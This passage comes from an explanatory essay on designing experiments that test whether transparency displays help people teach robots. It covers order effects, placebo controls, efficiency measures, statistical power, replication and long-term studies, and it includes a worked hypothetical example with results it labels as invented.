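If each person teaches both with and without the display, differences between good and bad teachers largely cancel out, so the experiment needs fewer people. But everybody gets practice, which can favour whichever condition comes last, as it may have done in Huang and colleagues' online study. In the first experiment in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Sena and Howard, 2019), 30 people guided a small robot through a maze in three phases: without a display, with a picture of the paths it had learned, and with the picture plus some rules. Sena and Howard don't report varying the order, so this experiment may have the same problem.

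In the chair-assembly study, each of the three conditions came first for four of the 12 people. This balances the effects of ordinary practice across conditions, but not the effects of what people learn from the display itself. Someone who learns from a display that the robot can't perceive shape will still know this in later lessons without the display, which makes the display look less useful than it is. Comparing only first lessons would avoid this problem but leave four people per condition. Assigning each person to a single condition would also avoid it, but would require recruiting many more people.

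People may also do better, or think they have, because they expect a clever display to help. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) falsely told people that an AI would adapt the difficulty of word puzzles to them. In the first experiment, with 369 people, those who believed in the AI expected to do better. In the second, 100 people worked with and without the supposed help and rated their performance higher with it. Error rates didn't change significantly in either experiment. In a follow-up, *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), people performed better and responded faster with a fake AI, even after the researchers told them to expect poor results, so telling participants to be sceptical is not a reliable precaution.

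The control group needs a display that looks as interesting as the real one, changes as often and has an equally promising introduction. Replaying the graph from another lesson would meet these requirements, but the false information might mislead the control group and make the real display look good by comparison. True but irrelevant information, such as the temperature of the robot's motors, avoids this problem. Kosch and colleagues searched a large computing library and found only four studies that used such a control.

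### Equal time or equal numbers of examples

A display takes time to read, so the designer must decide whether to give both groups the same number of minutes or the same number of examples. Sena and Howard define two measures that can give opposite answers:

efficacy = |R ∩ B| / |B|

efficiency = efficacy / number of demonstrations

Here B is the set of cases the teacher wants the robot to handle, and R is the set it can handle. If a robot can handle 20 of 100 cases after one demonstration, its efficacy and efficiency are both 0.2. If it can handle all 100 after ten demonstrations, its efficacy is 1 but its efficiency is 0.1. Efficiency is therefore higher for the shorter lesson, even though only the longer one taught the robot to handle every case.

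This matters in their second experiment, in which 36 plant nursery workers taught a robot arm to remove plants from a tray of 100. Each person taught it from scratch three times, for up to 15 minutes. The last column below shows the average number of plants per session that the robot hadn't learned to handle, across the 27 sessions in each group.

| What the teacher saw during the lesson | Efficiency | Plants not learned, per session |
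|---|---|---|
| No attempts by the robot | 12.8% | 18 |
| The robot repeating the last demonstration | 13.9% | 23 |
| Attempts at plants the teacher chose | 15.3% | 18 |
| Attempts at the four corners and the centre | 23.5% | 31 |

The attempts at the corners and centre showed people how far the robot could generalise, and people gave almost no redundant demonstrations. But each attempt took about 25 seconds, so people spent two minutes watching after every demonstration. They either ran out of time or stopped too early, and their robots ended up with the most gaps. This condition was best only per demonstration, though Sena and Howard call it the best-performing one. Efficiency rose by roughly 70% to 80% in their two experiments. They report improvements of about 169% and 180%, but those figures are ratios of the new efficiency to the old.

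A busy owner cares about how long teaching takes, while someone whose demonstrations use up materials may care more about how many examples the machine needs. The designer can record the machine's performance and the elapsed time after every example, then report how the interfaces compare on both measures.

### Real learners, simulated teachers and experts

A scripted learner gives every teacher the same experience, which let MacGlashan and colleagues show that people respond differently when different dogs take the same detour. But it can't show whether those responses help a learner learn. *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?* (Ayub, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) notes that most earlier studies of how people teach robots used a robot that didn't learn from the teaching. Only a real learner can fully test an interface, though it adds noise because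 a lucky early example can give two equally good lessons different results.

*Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses simulated teachers because they are quick, repeatable and easy to control. They can show whether a signal contains enough information to help an ideal teacher, as in Huang and colleagues' simulations, but not whether it helps real people, who get bored and may mistake a glance for a nod. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an algorithm whose promising results came entirely from a simulated teacher, and calls for tests with people.

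Language models can imitate users more realistically, but not yet reliably. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared how often AI agents succeeded at tasks with real and simulated users. On tasks where the agents always failed with simulated users, they succeeded 31% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where they succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, they succeeded 39% of the time with people. These agents weren't learning from their users, but errors in both directions suggest that simulated people may be a poor guide for choosing between displays. Simulation is better for rejecting a display that wouldn't help even an ideal teacher.

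The human teachers should resemble the eventual users. The nursery workers were a sensible choice for testing a nursery robot because they knew about plants but not robots. Knowing about robots may not help much. In Ayub and colleagues' study, people with robot programming experience showed the robot an average of 6.1 images per object, while the others showed it 3.9, but the experienced group's robots were no more accurate. When researchers act as the teachers, as in the TurtleBot comparison, the results show what is possible with a method but not how well most people will do with it.

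### How many people it takes

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, with a two-sided test at the 5% level. For two separate groups, *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives an approximate formula for the number of people in each:

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

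Here d is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary. If robots' scores have a standard deviation of 16 percentage points and the designer wants to detect a gain of 8, d is 0.5. The formula gives 63 people per group, and an exact calculation gives 64. Halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed, and a d of 0.2 requires about 393 per group. With 17 people per group, the experiment has 80% power only if the difference is at least about one standard deviation, or 16 points.

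Testing each person in both conditions reduces the number of participants needed, but even this design requires more than 50 people to detect an effect size (d) of 0.4, according to Brysbaert (2019) in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*. Experiments that compare separate groups or test interactions between variables can need 100, 200 or more. The median user study at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, had 20 participants, according to figures cited in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026). *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) estimates that an experiment like its own, with 25 people, would clearly support one of its main hypotheses only 41% of the time.

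If a display improves learning by half a standard deviation, an experiment with 17 people per group has only about a 29% chance of detecting the improvement. If the measured difference is 0.1 standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to +0.8, so the display could be seriously harmful or very helpful. The Tetris experiment, with 16 to 19 people per group, has this problem.

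Significant results from small experiments are also unreliable. With 17 people per group, a difference has to reach about 0.7 standard deviations to be significant. If the true difference is 0.5, every significant result in the right direction exaggerates it by at least 40%. A surprising result may well be false. Suppose one in ten surprising ideas is right, and researchers test 100 of them with 29% power. They will detect about 3 of the 10 correct ideas and get false positives for 4 or 5 of the other 90, so most of their discoveries will be wrong.

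The small sample in the PR2 experiment is a reason to repeat the experiment before relying on it. A comparison between nine people who understood the gaze and eight who didn't would have 80% power only to detect a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations or more.

### An evaluation from hypothesis to verdict

Suppose a robot learns to load a dishwasher from demonstrations. Its designer adds a tablet display with a bar for each kind of item, showing how confident the robot is about loading it. The designer hypothesizes that people will use the bars to choose more useful demonstrations, and that after 20 minutes of teaching, the robot will correctly load at least 8 percentage points more of 40 unseen items than it would without the display. The designer decides in advance that a smaller gain wouldn't justify the tablet.

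A pilot study suggests a standard deviation of 16 points, so the designer recruits 128 people who have never taught a robot and randomly assigns 64 to each group. The control group's tablet has just as many bars, but they show motor temperatures. After the lesson, everyone predicts the robot's success with each kind of item, with the tablet switched off. These are the invented results:

| | Confidence bars | Temperature bars |
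|---|---|---|
| Average error of people's predictions, in percentage points | 12 | 25 |
| Share of demonstrations for the robot's weakest kinds of item | 58% | 35% |
| Demonstrations in 20 minutes | 14 | 20 |
| Unseen items loaded correctly | 62% | 61% |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 41 | 33 |

People understood the robot much better and chose demonstrations accordingly, but the robot learned no more. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in learning runs from about −5 to +7 points. This excludes the 8-point gain, so the designer can reject the display for 20-minute lessons. With 17 people per group, the interval would have run from −10 to +12, and the designer could not have ruled out either no gain or an 8-point gain.

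The table suggests that this happened because the display improved people's choices but took time they could have used to give more demonstrations. People with the confidence bars gave about 8 of their 14 demonstrations (58%) on the weakest kinds of item, while the control group gave about 7 of 20 (35%). To check, the designer retrains the robot on only the first ten demonstrations from each person. It now loads 55% of the unseen items correctly after lessons with confidence bars and 47% after the others. The better choices did help, but in the full lessons the control group made up for its worse choices by giving more demonstrations.

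Other results would have pointed to other faults. If people had predicted no better with the bars, they probably hadn't noticed or understood them. If they had predicted well but chosen the same demonstrations as the control group, they needed advice on which demonstrations to choose. If the robot had learned no more even from equal numbers of demonstrations, the designer could have trained it on an expert's lesson. If it still learned poorly, that would suggest it lacked something it needed, such as a way to perceive depth. If it learned well, that would suggest people had chosen the right kinds of item but demonstrated them badly, perhaps by putting every bowl in the same place.

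The designer's next version shows only the kind of item that is hardest for the robot, so people can read it at a glance. This version needs a new experiment with new people, because the designer thought of the ten-demonstration analysis after seeing the results.

### Whether findings repeat

In *Crisis Ahead?*, Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022) ask whether experiments with people and robots have the same replication problems as psychology. In a 2015 project, researchers repeated 100 psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did (*Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*). Replications with robots are rare, partly because, as *Speed Dating with Voice User Interfaces* points out, laboratories use many different robots, which are often expensive or proprietary.

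No meta-analysis seems to have combined the experiments on learner signals. Combining them would be difficult because teams measure different things, such as lines cleared in Tetris or seconds spent naming buttons. The closest substitutes are follow-ups by the same researchers, which have often weakened the first result. Signals that helped people teach a biased virtual learner helped only about half of those who taught the PR2 robot, and Honeycutt and colleagues found less evidence in their second paper that corrections reduce trust.

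In *A Primer for Conducting Experiments in Human–Robot Interaction*, Hoffman and Zhao give guidelines for planning, analysing and reporting more rigorous experiments. Fischer, in *Effect confirmed, patient dead*, objects that too much concern with replication makes field studies nearly impossible and draws attention away from how people and settings change the meaning of a signal. The PR2 study supports both sides. It was too small to be conclusive, but a larger experiment that didn't ask people what the gaze meant could have averaged together those who understood it and those who didn't, giving a precise result that described neither group.

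### Whether effects last

The best long-term evidence comes from *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction* (Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues, 2023), in which 60 students taught a Fetch robot 25 household objects in five sessions, spread over 25 days on average. A third of the students taught a version that trained only on the latest session's images and forgot earlier objects. Another third taught a version that kept a compact summary of each object, and the rest taught one that stored every image and retrained on all of them.

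The forgetful robot's accuracy fell from about 50% to 25%. Trust in it fell from 2.5 to 1.5 out of 5, and its usability rating fell from 73 to 59 out of 100. With the other two robots, neither rating changed significantly between the first and last sessions. Workload stayed low with all three. Most of this would not have shown up in a single session, because the forgetful robot began with about the same accuracy as the one that kept summaries.

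Even the better robots reached only about 45% to 60% accuracy, compared with over 90% when researchers taught them or used prepared images. But people chose which objects to test, and some mostly tested new ones, which made the forgetful robot look better than it was. To compare the robots fairly, researchers would also need to give each one the same test.

Everyone saw the same display, so the study can't show whether the benefits of transparency last. The nursery experiment comes closer to showing this because it had three lessons. In the first, attempts at the corners and centre were not significantly more efficient than the other two kinds of robot attempt, but by the third they were about twice as efficient. People may need practice before a display helps them. But all three lessons covered one task, and the experiment didn't test people weeks later.

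Ayub and colleagues' 40-person study, which seems to share many participants with the larger one, suggests where a lasting display might help. By the fifth session, people with programming experience were showing the forgetful robot 11.5 images of each object, while the others showed it 3.1. More images of new objects couldn't stop it from forgetting old ones. Only 6 of the 40 people retaught anything from an earlier session, according to the paper's results, although the share given in its discussion is almost half.

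Ayub and colleagues suggest showing how often the teacher has taught each object and how many images the robot is likely to need. The display should also include the robot's current accuracy on old objects, because the other figures wouldn't reveal forgetting. Researchers could give this display to half the teachers for three sessions and then remove it for two. If those teachers kept going back to old objects after it was removed, they would have learned something about teaching the robot, but if they stopped, the display would need to be permanent.
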